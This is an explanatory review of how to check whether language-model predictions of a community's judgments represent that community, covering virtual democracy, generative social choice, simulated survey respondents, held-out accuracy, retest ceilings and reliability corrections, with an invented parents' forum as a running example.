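# Checking whether a language model's predictions of a community's judgments represent that community

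## The claim to be checked and the human data used to check it

An extrapolated verdict is a prediction of how a person or community would judge a case they have not judged. Researchers and AI companies now use language models to predict communities' judgments in this way. Members of the community state some principles in their own words or rate a set of example cases, and the model uses this material to judge a new case. A developer, a moderator or an official then reports that "this community would approve". The community is the defined set of people in whose name someone gives the verdict, such as the adults of a country, the volunteers of a charity or the members of an online forum.

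A language model's prediction that "this community would approve" reads like the result of a survey that no one has run. Checking it requires human data, and the right kind depends on what the prediction is supposed to mean.

### A public consultation on AI behavior

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) consulted about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Participants did not read the Spec. Each of them ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, and explained the rankings. OpenAI also built a "Model Spec Ranker", a model instructed to rank the same responses by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual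 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning participants' rankings, each of four responses to one prompt, into general rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept the drafts that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other version, a researcher drafted the changes, and a model judged whether the participants' written explanations supported, refuted or did not address each draft. The researcher noticed things that the automated version missed, such as the weight the crowd would give to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Either way, a model or a staff member decided what general rule the participants would want, and OpenAI's assistant must apply any adopted rule to requests that no participant saw.

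OpenAI did not ask the participants about the final proposals, and it concedes that finding the true answer would mean "going back to ask humans directly". The 80% figure doesn't measure how well anyone can predict the participants' views on new prompts, because it comes from comparing people with a model that was applying OpenAI's own document, on prompts those people had already ranked.

Other consultations collect principles instead of rankings. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as the user's approval before the agent finalizes an action. Applying these principles requires deciding which tasks are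 low-risk. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) left this kind of decision to the model, which it trained on principles gathered from a representative sample of US adults.

### Virtual democracy

Virtual democracy, in which a learned model stands in for a voter, predates this use of language models. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) developed it for self-driving cars. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a car with failed brakes should spare. In this dataset, 1.3 million people made 18.25 million choices between two outcomes.

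The method has four steps: collect choices, learn a model of each voter, merge the models into one, and use the merged model to pick the winner when a new dilemma comes up. Each outcome x is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many children or dogs it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Voter i has a list of weights β_i, one per feature, and values an outcome at β_i·x plus some random noise. The chance that the voter prefers x to z is then

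P(x over z) = Φ(β_i·(x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the voter's recorded choices most probable. The merged model is simply the average of everyone's weights, and the car takes the outcome that this average values most. The authors prove that, for a model of this form, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for rising in the rankings will accept the same winner.

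The merged model picked the same winner as the individual models in 98.2% of test dilemmas with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how little is lost by averaging the individual models, not how accurately the models predict people's judgments. Noothigattu and colleagues note that nobody knows what the 1.3 million real voters would have chosen together. The researchers tested the individual models separately, using simulated voters whose true preferences they knew. The learned models led to the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. The real voters had supplied about 14 choices each.

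*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea more directly, by comparing models with the people they were meant to represent. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, sends surplus food from shops and schools to organizations that can hand it out. The researchers asked its donors, recipients, volunteers and staff to build the rule for matching donations to organizations. The sample was tiny, with 23 people starting and 15 finishing every session. Participants answered questions of the form "which of these two organizations should get this donation?", and a program learned a model from each person's answers. They could also write a scoring rule by hand. Each person then looked at both models, with examples of the decisions they led to, and kept the one that better reflected their beliefs. For every new donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and the system adds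 up the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher it stands in each ranking. Many participants answered as many as 100 questions, and their models predicted such choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

Writers on virtual democracy usually list kidney exchange as a third example, though it fits less well. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, showed 289 online participants all 28 pairings of eight invented patients and asked who should get the kidney. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problems won 94.0% of the choices in which that profile appeared. A 70-year-old with the same habits and health won 56.1%. The researchers used these answers to estimate a single set of weights for the whole group, which served only to break ties between plans with equal numbers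 of transplants. They did not model individual participants or simulate a vote.

All three systems need options that fit a fixed list of features, and an AI assistant's behavior in an unfamiliar situation seldom fits one. Language models remove this restriction because they take both the case and the person's views as ordinary text. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) draws the link to virtual democracy and uses a language model to predict participants' opinions of statements written after they gave their views. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) is closer to the original virtual democracy work. It uses 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies. Several language models were trained on the choices of half the participants, then predicted the other half's choices from short demographic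 descriptions. The best model got 77% right. Those models are long out of date, so their accuracy matters less than the study's design, which tested predictions of single choices separately from predictions of the group's overall preferences.

In the newest version, the stand-in also argues for the person it represents. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built agents that interview a person about AI safety policy and then speak for that person in a written discussion with other agents, which ends in a budget split across four priorities. In an experiment with 746 people, participants preferred this to giving their input to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, but most would rather have taken part themselves. In earlier runs with simulated people, an agent told to write longer messages or to cooperate less pulled the final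 budget closer to its own person's wishes. The outcome therefore depends on how people instruct their agents as well as on what they want. The researchers recommend using the method to amplify human input, not to replace it.

### Three things a model can predict

In an invented example, an online forum has 20,000 members, all of them parents. Its moderators want to know whether members think an AI assistant should summarize a 15-year-old's chats for a parent. If the moderators could ask everyone, 12,000 members (60%) would approve and 8,000 would not. They cannot ask everyone, so they collect ratings from a sample of 100 members, called the panel, and use a model to predict the other members' ratings.

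The model could predict one member's rating, such as whether this father would approve. It could predict the approval share, the fraction of the community that would approve, which is 60%. Or it could predict the majority verdict, which is "approve" because more than half would approve. Predicting one of these well guarantees little about predicting the others well, as four imaginary models show.

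| What the model does | Members it gets right | Approval share it implies | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts "approve" for everyone | 60% | 100% | right |
| Assigns "approve" at random to 60% of members | 52% | 60% | right |
| Gets all 8,000 opponents right but takes 4,000 approvers for opponents | 80% | 40% | wrong |
| Takes 2,000 approvers for opponents and 2,000 opponents for approvers | 80% | 60% | right |

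Predicting "approve" for everyone is a baseline, a simple rule that uses no information about individuals. It predicts individual members' judgments more accurately than the random model, which is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, but it misses the approval share by 40 points. The last two models make the same number of mistakes, but one of them reverses the forum's verdict because all its mistakes run in the same direction. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise in their voters' answers to cancel out once they combined the models. That is reasonable for careless answers, but much less so for errors that fall mostly on one side of a question. Gudiño and colleagues give some reason to worry about such one-sided errors, because their models predicted the choices of liberal participants better than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better with college-educated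 participants than with the rest.

Accuracy on the share who approve does not guarantee accuracy on the majority verdict. A model that puts approval at 48% is only 12 points off but gets the majority wrong, while one that puts it at 95% is 35 points off and gets the majority right. Reporting only that "the forum approves" also omits the 8,000 parents who object, which matters more when the same people lose repeatedly. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a fixed bloc of 51% will settle every decision if the most popular option always wins. Averaging the voters' models does not solve this. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), once two groups start to misreport their answers strategically, the larger group prevails in every case whenever they reach a pure-strategy equilibrium,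 in which neither group gains by changing its answers.

### The measurements

If 60 of the 100 panel members approve, that number is partly due to chance. Even if exactly 60% of the community approved, about 95% of random panels of this size would contain between 50 and 70 approvers, so the panel estimates the approval share only to within about ten points. It is more reliable for identifying the majority view, because fewer than 3% of such panels would fail to show a majority in favor.

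One question is also too few to test a model, so the moderators have the panel rate 50 cases of AI behavior and give the model the ratings for 40 of them. The other ten cases provide the held-out ratings, human ratings that the moderators withhold from the model and use only to score its predictions. Gudiño and colleagues held out people instead, by splitting their participants in half. Both halves had chosen among the same 67 policies, so the test covered new people but familiar questions. The claim that a community would approve of something it has never considered has to be tested on new questions, with either familiar or new people.

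The scores need to be compared with how consistent people are, because people disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. Inter-rater agreement is how often two different people give the same judgment on the same case; on the chat-summary question, two randomly chosen parents agree 52% of the time. Test-retest agreement is how often one person gives the same judgment when asked again later. If a mother would answer differently next month, no model can be sure of matching her. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach given that human answers are partly random. Researchers also compute reliability for groups. The 95% that Gudiño and colleagues report is the test-retest reliability of their whole sample's combined preferences, and it does not measure how consistent any single participant was.

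Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities or shares match people's answers. Across all the cases where a well-calibrated model predicts 60% approval, about 60% of the answers are approvals.

Endorsement is a different kind of evidence, in which a member sees a verdict and then states that it represents their judgment. The volunteers and staff of 412 Food Rescue gave an early form of endorsement when they chose the model that would vote on their behalf, but they endorsed a model and some sample decisions, not each later verdict.

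People who work on these predictions disagree about how much of this evidence is enough, and their positions fall into five views:

- Accuracy on held-out ratings is sufficient, since a model that predicts judgments it has not seen has done what anyone asked of it.
- An accuracy score means nothing until one knows how consistent people are with themselves and with each other.
- The model must reproduce the whole spread of opinion in the community, including the minority positions that a single verdict hides.
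- The people in whose name the model gives its verdicts must see those verdicts and endorse them.
- No prediction, however accurate, can represent people, because representation requires that they take part or authorize someone to act for them.

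## The view that accuracy on held-out ratings is enough

The claim that 60% of the parents on a forum would approve is a prediction of what they would answer if asked. On this view, the only test it needs is to ask some of them and compare their answers with the prediction. It doesn't matter how the model arrived at 60%, or whether the parents like having a model speak for them. In the same way, readers trust an election pollster whose forecasts keep matching the vote count, though few of them know how the pollster weights the sample.

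A held-out test is also hard to pass by sounding right. A language model can write a persuasive account of why a mother would object whether or not she would, but that doesn't help it match a rating it hasn't seen. Accuracy may bring other good properties too. For example, accurate enough predictions can mathematically guarantee fair treatment of minorities. Research on generative social choice has developed this argument furthest.

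### Generative social choice

Voting theory offers guarantees of fairness, but mostly for choices from a fixed list, and people's opinions on a subject like abortion aren't a fixed list. Fish and colleagues devised a method that takes free-text opinions from n people and produces a slate of k statements meant to represent them in proportion. A language model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement and writes new statements for a given group. The researchers first prove what follows if the model does both perfectly, then measure how close a real model comes to that.

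They prove a property called balanced justified representation. A slate of k statements for n people has this property if each person can be matched to one statement, with n/k people per statement, so that no group of n/k or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their own statements below it. For 100 people and five statements, n/k is 20.

A simple procedure avoids such failures. The model writes the statement with the highest minimum rating among its 20 keenest supporters. The procedure matches those 20 people to it, sets them aside, and repeats with the remaining 80, and so on, until the slate has five statements. Suppose 20 people would all give a 5 to some statement missing from the slate. When the first of them was matched, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written that statement. The one it wrote must have had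 a minimum rating at least as high, so everyone matched to it, including this person, rates it 5 or higher, and the group has no complaint of the required kind.

Every rating the procedure uses is a prediction, including the ratings of the slate, so how useful the proof is depends on how accurate the predictions are.

### The test on abortion opinions

In August 2024 the researchers recruited 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Each answered four open questions about abortion and summarized their position in three sentences. They then rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating in writing. The median participant spent 26 minutes on the writing.

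For the test, Fish and colleagues withheld one of a person's five ratings, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the other four along with everything else the person had written, and asked it to predict the missing rating. They repeated this for every person and every statement, producing 500 predictions.

The model answers with a single digit, and before producing it, assigns a probability to each possible digit. The researchers used the average of this distribution instead of the most likely digit. If the model gives a 10% probability to 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the predicted rating is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. Decimal ratings make ties less common when the procedure picks the 20 people who like a statement most.

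The predictions missed the true rating by 0.93 points on average. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because the paper doesn't report the error of a simple rule, such as always predicting a statement's average rating. But the procedure only needs the ratings in the right order, so Fish and colleagues also compared predictions in pairs. Among pairs with different true ratings, the higher prediction matched the higher rating 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a rule that always predicts the same number. Most mistakes involved ratings one step apart.

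A model could compare many pairs of ratings correctly with very little understanding of individuals, for instance by learning which statements are popular. That wouldn't help it compare two people's ratings of the same statement, yet the model was right on 83.3% of those pairs. Learning that some people rate everything highly wouldn't help it compare two ratings by the same person, and it was right on 87.4% of those pairs.

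Strictly, each figure rules out only one of these explanations. A rule that combined a statement's popularity with a person's generosity could beat 50% on both tests. But it would rank people in the same order for every statement, so the participants it predicted would most support legal abortion would also be the ones it predicted would most support banning it. Such a rule would be very unlikely to reach 83.3%, so Fish and colleagues can reasonably conclude that the model predicted how particular people respond to particular statements.

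The weaker point is that the model could learn a lot from the other four ratings. Two of the five example statements were close to duplicates. One called for legal and accessible abortion because women have the right to decide about their bodies, and the other called abortion a personal decision between a woman and her doctor. People's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.88. So in 200 of the 500 predictions, the model had the same person's rating of a nearly identical statement.

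### Brazilian voters and a tougher comparison

An earlier experiment did compare its models with a strong alternative. Gudiño and colleagues were testing augmented democracy, an idea César Hidalgo introduced in 2018. It would give each citizen a software agent that can express their preferences on individual policies, so that they need not choose between whole party programs. The experiment used Brazilian participants' choices between pairs of proposals from the candidates' programs in the 2022 presidential election. The training data included each choice twice, with the proposals in both orders, because language models tend to favor an option for its position.

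The baseline was a "bundle rule", which predicts that a left-wing participant always picks the proposal from Lula's program and a conservative always picks the one from Bolsonaro's. It uses only each person's political leaning, which predicts many choices in a polarized election. The models still beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons, covering six models and four combinations of voter and program. When left-wing participants chose a proposal of Lula's, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The rule makes no prediction for two proposals from the same program, where the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

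The predictions also helped estimate the group's view. Gudiño and colleagues scored each proposal by its win rate, the fraction of its pairings it won. Win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. With a sample of a quarter of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points, so the method mainly helps when the sample is very small.

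Some of these models were inconsistent, and in certain cases fewer than 70% of their answers stayed the same when the two proposals swapped places. Someone who thinks accuracy is enough can accept this, because inconsistent answers already lower the accuracy score and need no separate penalty. The experiment's choice of comparison is still worth copying.

### From prediction error to a weaker guarantee

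The proof behind generative social choice assumes perfect predictions, so it doesn't directly apply to predictions with an average error of 0.93. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much the guarantee weakens when predictions are imperfect. They call predictions β-accurate if, for every person and every statement, the predicted rating is within β of the rating the person would really give. Their revised procedure first accepts only statements with top predicted ratings, then lowers the threshold step by step. With β-accurate predictions, its guarantee weakens by 2β.

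Prediction errors of up to β can lower the guaranteed rating by 2β. Suppose again that 20 people would all give some statement a 5, and that β is 1. Their predicted ratings may be as low as 4, so the procedure is only sure to find the statement once the bar has dropped to 4. The first of the 20 to be matched therefore gets a statement with a predicted rating of at least 4, which they may actually rate 3. Perfect predictions would have guaranteed a 5. If β is 3, the procedure guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 6.

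Flaws in the written statements weaken the guarantee further. If supporters like the model's statement less than the best possible one by up to δ points, the total loss is 2β + δ. If the statement attracts only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have, a group must be 1/γ times as large for the guarantee to cover it. Boehmer and his co-authors show that no procedure that relies on such predictions can always keep the total loss below 2β + δ.

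This is a strong reason to measure accuracy, but a held-out test doesn't measure β. The guarantee needs a limit on the error for every person and every statement, including statements the model has yet to write, while the test reports an average over 500 cases. An average error of 0.93 could mean that every prediction is off by about one point. It could also mean that 90% are off by 0.5 and the rest by 4.8, which would make the guarantee worthless. The people whose ratings were predicted badly might well be a minority with unusual views. The model rarely misordered ratings more than one step apart, which suggests that large errors were uncommon but doesn't set a limit on their size.

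Boehmer and colleagues also simulated the procedure with 60 artificial participants whose preferences they knew. The slates were much closer to proportional than the worst case allows. But when the researchers introduced modest errors of every kind (β and δ at 1, on a scale that spans 20 points), 45 of 100 slates broke the original guarantee, and with β and δ at 2 all 100 did. Participants' average rating of their own statement fell much more gradually, from 4.49 without errors to 4.26 and then 3.44, so an average can stay fairly high while sizable groups go unrepresented.

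The researchers' check of their predictions against real judgments was fairly limited. Their main experiments used online drug reviews and comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and they could not ask the people who wrote them to rate the slates. Instead, they treated the ratings from a second predictor, also built on GPT-4o but instructed to reason step by step, as the true ratings. To validate both predictors, they used 51 Bowling Green users who had each upvoted at least five comments by other people and downvoted at least five. A predictor passed for a given user if its average score for five upvoted comments was higher than for five downvoted ones. Each predictor passed for 84% of users, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

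That is evidence from real votes, but comparing two averages of five is much easier than predicting a single rating, and it gives no value for β. The two predictors' estimates of the gap between each user's liked and disliked comments also had a correlation of only 0.13. Boehmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the second predictor is an independent check on the first. It is also a reason for doubt, because two good measures of how strongly people feel would normally be more correlated.

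### What supporters of this view have to concede

The abortion test covers five statements on one topic, and GPT-4o wrote all five under instructions to make them broadly appealing. Separate evidence is needed to show that such accuracy carries over to other kinds of cases. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that models are weak at predicting people's preferences over new statements, especially on contested topics, where generative social choice would be most useful. Abortion is highly contested, so the 2024 results count against this as a general rule. But the model in that test had several paragraphs from each person about abortion, far more than most consultations collect on their subject.

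A more serious gap is that the 100 participants never saw the statements the model wrote, so Fish and colleagues scored those statements with the model's own predictions. In one experiment, they drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and had the model write a statement that all four could accept. They scored this statement and the four participants' own statements by the lowest rating the model predicted any member of the group would give. The model's statement scored highest in 61.1% of the groups, compared with the 20% expected if it wrote no better than the participants.

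The comparison depends on the lowest of the four ratings that the model predicts for each statement, and the same kind of score decides which statements reach the slate. If several candidate statements are equally good and the predictions contain random errors, the one with the highest predicted score will tend to be one that the model overrates. The held-out test, with its average error of 0.93, could not detect this bias because the five example statements were not selected this way. Fish and colleagues partly addressed this with a second survey, in which a fresh sample rated the finished slate. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend that participants vote on the slate alongside one another's statements before anyone adopts it.

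Predictions of a group's position are harder to check, because a group such as a political party has no single withheld answer to compare with the prediction. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) first models individual Brazilians, then builds stand-ins for Swiss political parties from agents modeled on their lawmakers. He points out that a personal agent can be compared with the preferences its owner has expressed, but a collective agent has to combine differing views without erasing the differences.

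The newest work in this line depends just as heavily on accuracy and has less human data to measure it with. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study a system that queries simulated individuals whenever a user asks a contentious question. They prove that it is enough to simulate a random sample of people, whose size need grow only with the logarithm of the population. The system can then query a few of those simulations, perhaps ten out of a thousand, and still approximately represent the population. The quality of the approximation depends on how closely each simulation matches the person it stands for. Their experiments, on political questions and personal advice, had no human ratings to measure that match, so they tested only how well the chosen simulations represent the other simulations.

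## The view that accuracy must be measured against human consistency

In the test on abortion opinions, the model's predictions missed people's ratings by 0.93 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Whether that is good depends on how much the same people's ratings would change if they rated the statements again. If their second ratings typically differed from their first by 0.9 points, the model would predict their ratings about as well as their own earlier ratings do, but if the difference were only 0.2 points, the model could be much more accurate.

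People who hold this view accept held-out ratings as the right test, but they interpret a model's score only alongside a baseline's score and a measure of how consistent people are, ideally their test-retest agreement. Measuring test-retest agreement is expensive because researchers have to find and pay the same participants again.

### Asking a thousand people twice

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to US adults for about two hours each. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, starting with "tell me the story of your life", and made up its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behavior, and completed a personality inventory, five economic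 games with real money and five short experiments. Two weeks later, 1,052 of them repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers give a language model information about that person and have it answer as the person would. In the November 2026 version of the study, the model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Combined simulation uses the interview transcript and the person's survey answers, except the answers the model has to predict. Demographic simulation uses only a few facts, such as age, gender, race and political leaning. The researchers dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to something in the interview, which left 150.

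The table shows how often each method matched the answers people gave the first time. The last two columns, calculated from the first column, compare each score with the retest in two ways.

| Method | Answers matched | Score divided by retest | Share of the distance from baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question (baseline) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
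| Interview simulation | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Combined simulation | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants, two weeks later (retest) | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The model predicted 72.8% of the answers correctly. On the retest, the participants failed to reproduce a fifth of their own answers, so much of the model's error may come from their inconsistency. Without the retest, the model's accuracy would look mediocre.

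Moderators need to know whether a better model or a longer interview would improve the predictions, and they can't learn that from the raw score. Someone could fairly object that the raw score is enough for deciding whether to use a model at all. A moderator who acts on a wrong prediction of what a father thinks is no better off for learning that the father might have answered differently on another day.

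### Why dividing by the retest flatters a model

The 2024 version of the study became widely known for the figure of 85%. Its simulations, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the interviews alone, matched 68.85% of participants' answers, while participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85. People often misread this as the share of answers the simulations got right.

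The division is also misleading when people quote it correctly, because it makes every model look good. The same calculation on the 2026 results gives 92%, but a rule that gives everyone the most common answer gets 75% without using any information about individuals. Demographic simulation gets 76%.

It is more informative to measure from the baseline, which is the most common answer. The retest scored 20.2 points above that baseline and the combined simulation scored 13.5 points above it, about two thirds of the gap. Demographic simulation covered about a twentieth of the gap.

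This measure is slightly unfair to the simulation, because the baseline rule requires knowing the most common answer, which isn't available for a question nobody has asked yet, such as one about a new kind of AI behavior. A stronger baseline has the same limitation. Park and colleagues trained a conventional classifier, with no language model, on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. It scored 72.6%, almost exactly the same as the combined simulation. The simulation's advantage is that it needed no one else's answers to the question.

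Without a baseline, a score close to the human ceiling can suggest that a model understands people, even when a simple statistical method would score as well. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 language models answer a questionnaire as if they were Lithuanian employees who had already completed it, and scored how well the simulated answers reproduced the statistical patterns in the real answers. The best model scored 0.81 and the same people's real answers scored 0.89, so the model reached 91% of the ceiling. But a purely statistical model fitted only to other respondents' data scored 0.82.

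The other tasks in the study by Park and colleagues gave mixed results:

- On personality scores from 1 to 5, guessing the sample average for everyone missed by 0.65 points, the combined simulation by 0.47 and the participants' own retest by 0.30. The simulation covered about half the distance.
- In the economic games, where people chose how much money to share or contribute, the combined simulation's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice gave 0.28, and the retest gave 0.21. People were fairly consistent, so there was something to predict, and the simulation didn't predict it.

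Consistency also varies between groups. The gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points with demographic simulation and 5.2 points with the combined simulation. The groups' own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points. A model that predicts one group less accurately isn't necessarily biased against it, since that group's answers may be harder for anyone to predict.

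Comparing accuracy with a retest still doesn't show whether the simulated people, as a group, resemble a real population. The combined simulation's answers varied less than the participants' answers, and its opinions on different questions were too strongly correlated. It also exaggerated the effects in the five experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

### Three limits for one forum

As the forum example shows, a model can predict a mother's answer better than her own previous answer does, so the retest does not set an upper limit on the model's accuracy.

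On the forum, 60% of members say they approve of the chat summaries. Suppose the moderators ask the same members again a month later, and 18% of them contradict their earlier answer. Suppose also that every member has a stable view, and that each answer departs from it with the same probability e, independently each time. A member contradicts herself when exactly one of her two answers departs from her view, so

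2e(1 − e) = 0.18, which gives e = 0.1.

Because one answer in ten is a slip, the 60% who said "approve" include some opponents and leave out some approvers. If a fraction s of parents stably approve, the share who say "approve" is 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). Setting this to 0.60 gives s = 0.625, so 12,500 of the 20,000 parents stably approve.

| What is used to predict a member's next answer | How often it is right |
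|---|---|
| Another member's answer, chosen at random | 52% |
| One verdict, "approve", for everybody | 60% |
| The member's own earlier answer | 82% |
| The member's stable view | 90% |

A member's earlier answer correctly predicts her new one only 82% of the time, because either answer can be a slip. A model that always predicted her stable view would be right 90% of the time, missing only when her new answer was a slip. If the moderators issue one verdict for the whole forum, though, no model can match more than 60% of the answers. A score of 60% would therefore be the best possible for a single verdict but poor for a model that predicts members individually.

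The 90% figure depends on all members being equally likely to slip. Suppose instead that 36% of members have no view and answer at random, while the others always give the same answer. Half of the undecided members will contradict themselves, which is again 18% of all members. But a perfect predictor will now match all of the 64% with firm views and only half of the rest, so its accuracy is 82%. The true limit is between 82% and 90%, and two rounds of answers aren't enough to locate it more precisely.

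The same reasoning applies to the retest agreement of 79.5% on the General Social Survey. If every question were yes-or-no and equally prone to slips, the limit would be about 88%, and the combined simulation would have covered a little under half of the distance from the baseline to that limit. The true share is probably between that and two thirds.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, challenged the view, held by many machine learning researchers, that a model can do no better than the agreement between two human raters. They simulated two raters who sorted cases into two classes with some randomness, trained a simple model on 1,000 of their ratings, and tested it on 100 new cases. They repeated this procedure 100 times. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are correct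 with the share of true positives found. The raters scored 0.58 against each other, while the model scored 0.67 against the raters. Training on many ratings had averaged out the noise, so the model always gave the likelier answer, while the raters sometimes did not.

The two simulated raters followed the same rule, so the result applies equally to one rater who answers twice. In further simulations where the raters had different thresholds or were more consistent, the model still beat them under a wide range of conditions. It fell short when the raters relied heavily on information that the model didn't have. This matters for community judgments because a parent may be thinking of something that happened in her own family, which no model has been told about.

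### Separating noise from real disagreement

When two members give different answers, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may really disagree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for telling these cases apart and scoring a model only against what people really think.

They define a rater's primary label as the answer the rater would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly. Many datasets include a few questions that raters answered more than once, as a check on whether they were paying attention. They use these repeats to estimate the probability that a given label differs from the rater's primary label, which is the equivalent of the forum's 10%. They then use that probability to remove the noise from the labels, and compare each of the classifier's decisions with every rater's primary label rather than with the majority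 vote, as is usual.

Classifiers that detect toxic online comments are usually scored by the probability that they rate a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Published classifiers reached 0.95 on this measure. Gordon and colleagues found that even a classifier that matched every majority vote would score only 0.73 after the correction. The correction changed scores very little on tasks such as recognizing objects in images, where people rarely disagree.

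The lower score comes from disagreement among people, not from a flaw in the classifier. If three people in five find a comment toxic, removing it goes against the judgment of the other two. On the forum, correcting for the noise raises the best score for a single verdict only from 60% to 62.5%, because most of the parents' disagreement is real.

Researchers need to ask the same people a question more than once to separate noise from lasting disagreement, unless they make further assumptions. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one-off, anonymous answers to a forced choice between two options can't distinguish the two. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone is unsure and picks at random, that half the community firmly approves and the other half firmly objects, or that nobody has a view and people chose only because the survey required an answer.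 Collecting more answers of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a community that is merely unsure might accept either verdict, while a firmly divided one might need separate rules for each side.

Asking the same people twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts, and letting them decline to choose reveals how many have no view. The result for repeated answers is simple:

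(disagreement between different people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = τ/2

τ is the persistent part of the disagreement. If each "approve" counts as +1 and each "reject" as −1, τ is the variance across people of the average each person would reach if asked many times. It is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if half the community always approves and half always rejects. On the forum, two different members disagree 48% of the time and one member disagrees with herself 18% of the time. τ is twice this 30-point difference, or 0.60, so the parents' disagreement is largely persistent.

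The theorem concerns each question separately and assumes the answers are anonymous. If researchers know which rater gave which label, they can look for patterns across questions, as Gordon and colleagues do when a dataset has no repeated questions. But the result then depends on assumptions about those patterns that repeated questions would make unnecessary.

### Correcting correlations and panel averages

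Many studies report correlations instead of the percentage of matches. The standard way to adjust a correlation for inconsistent answers is Spearman's correction, which is more than a century old:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of people × reliability of the model)

Reliability is the correlation between two rounds of answers from the same source. On the survey questions with ordered answers, such as "agree" to "disagree", the combined simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' answers. Reliability was 0.76 for the participants and 0.98 for the simulation. Correcting for both gives 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98) = 0.74, an estimate of how closely the simulation's predictions would correlate with people's stable views.

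The square root is needed for the same reason that 82% and 90% differ on the forum. A retest compares two noisy answers, while a test of a perfect model would compare a stable view with one noisy answer. With a reliability of 0.76, a perfect model could reach a correlation of √0.76 = 0.87. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 instead of its square root would give 0.84, which is much too high. Park and colleagues divided this way for personality and the economic games in the 2024 version of their study, but used Spearman's correction in the 2026 version.

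Correcting for the model's own noise makes sense only if users can average that noise away by running the model many times. The correction hardly matters for a model with a reliability of 0.98, but it would matter a lot for some of the simulated survey respondents tested in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026). Researchers had tried to make such respondents less uniform by adding randomness or longer life stories. On one model, these changes cut the respondents' consistency over repeated questions to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

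If the target is a panel's average rating, most of the individual noise cancels out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n raters from the reliability r of a single rater:

R = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Suppose the ratings of two randomly chosen forum members correlate at 0.2 across the 50 cases. The average of ten members then has a reliability of 2 / 2.8 = 0.71, and the average of 100 members has a reliability of 20 / 20.8 = 0.96. The square root of the reliability is the correlation a perfect model could reach, which is 0.85 with the smaller panel's averages and 0.98 with the larger panel's.

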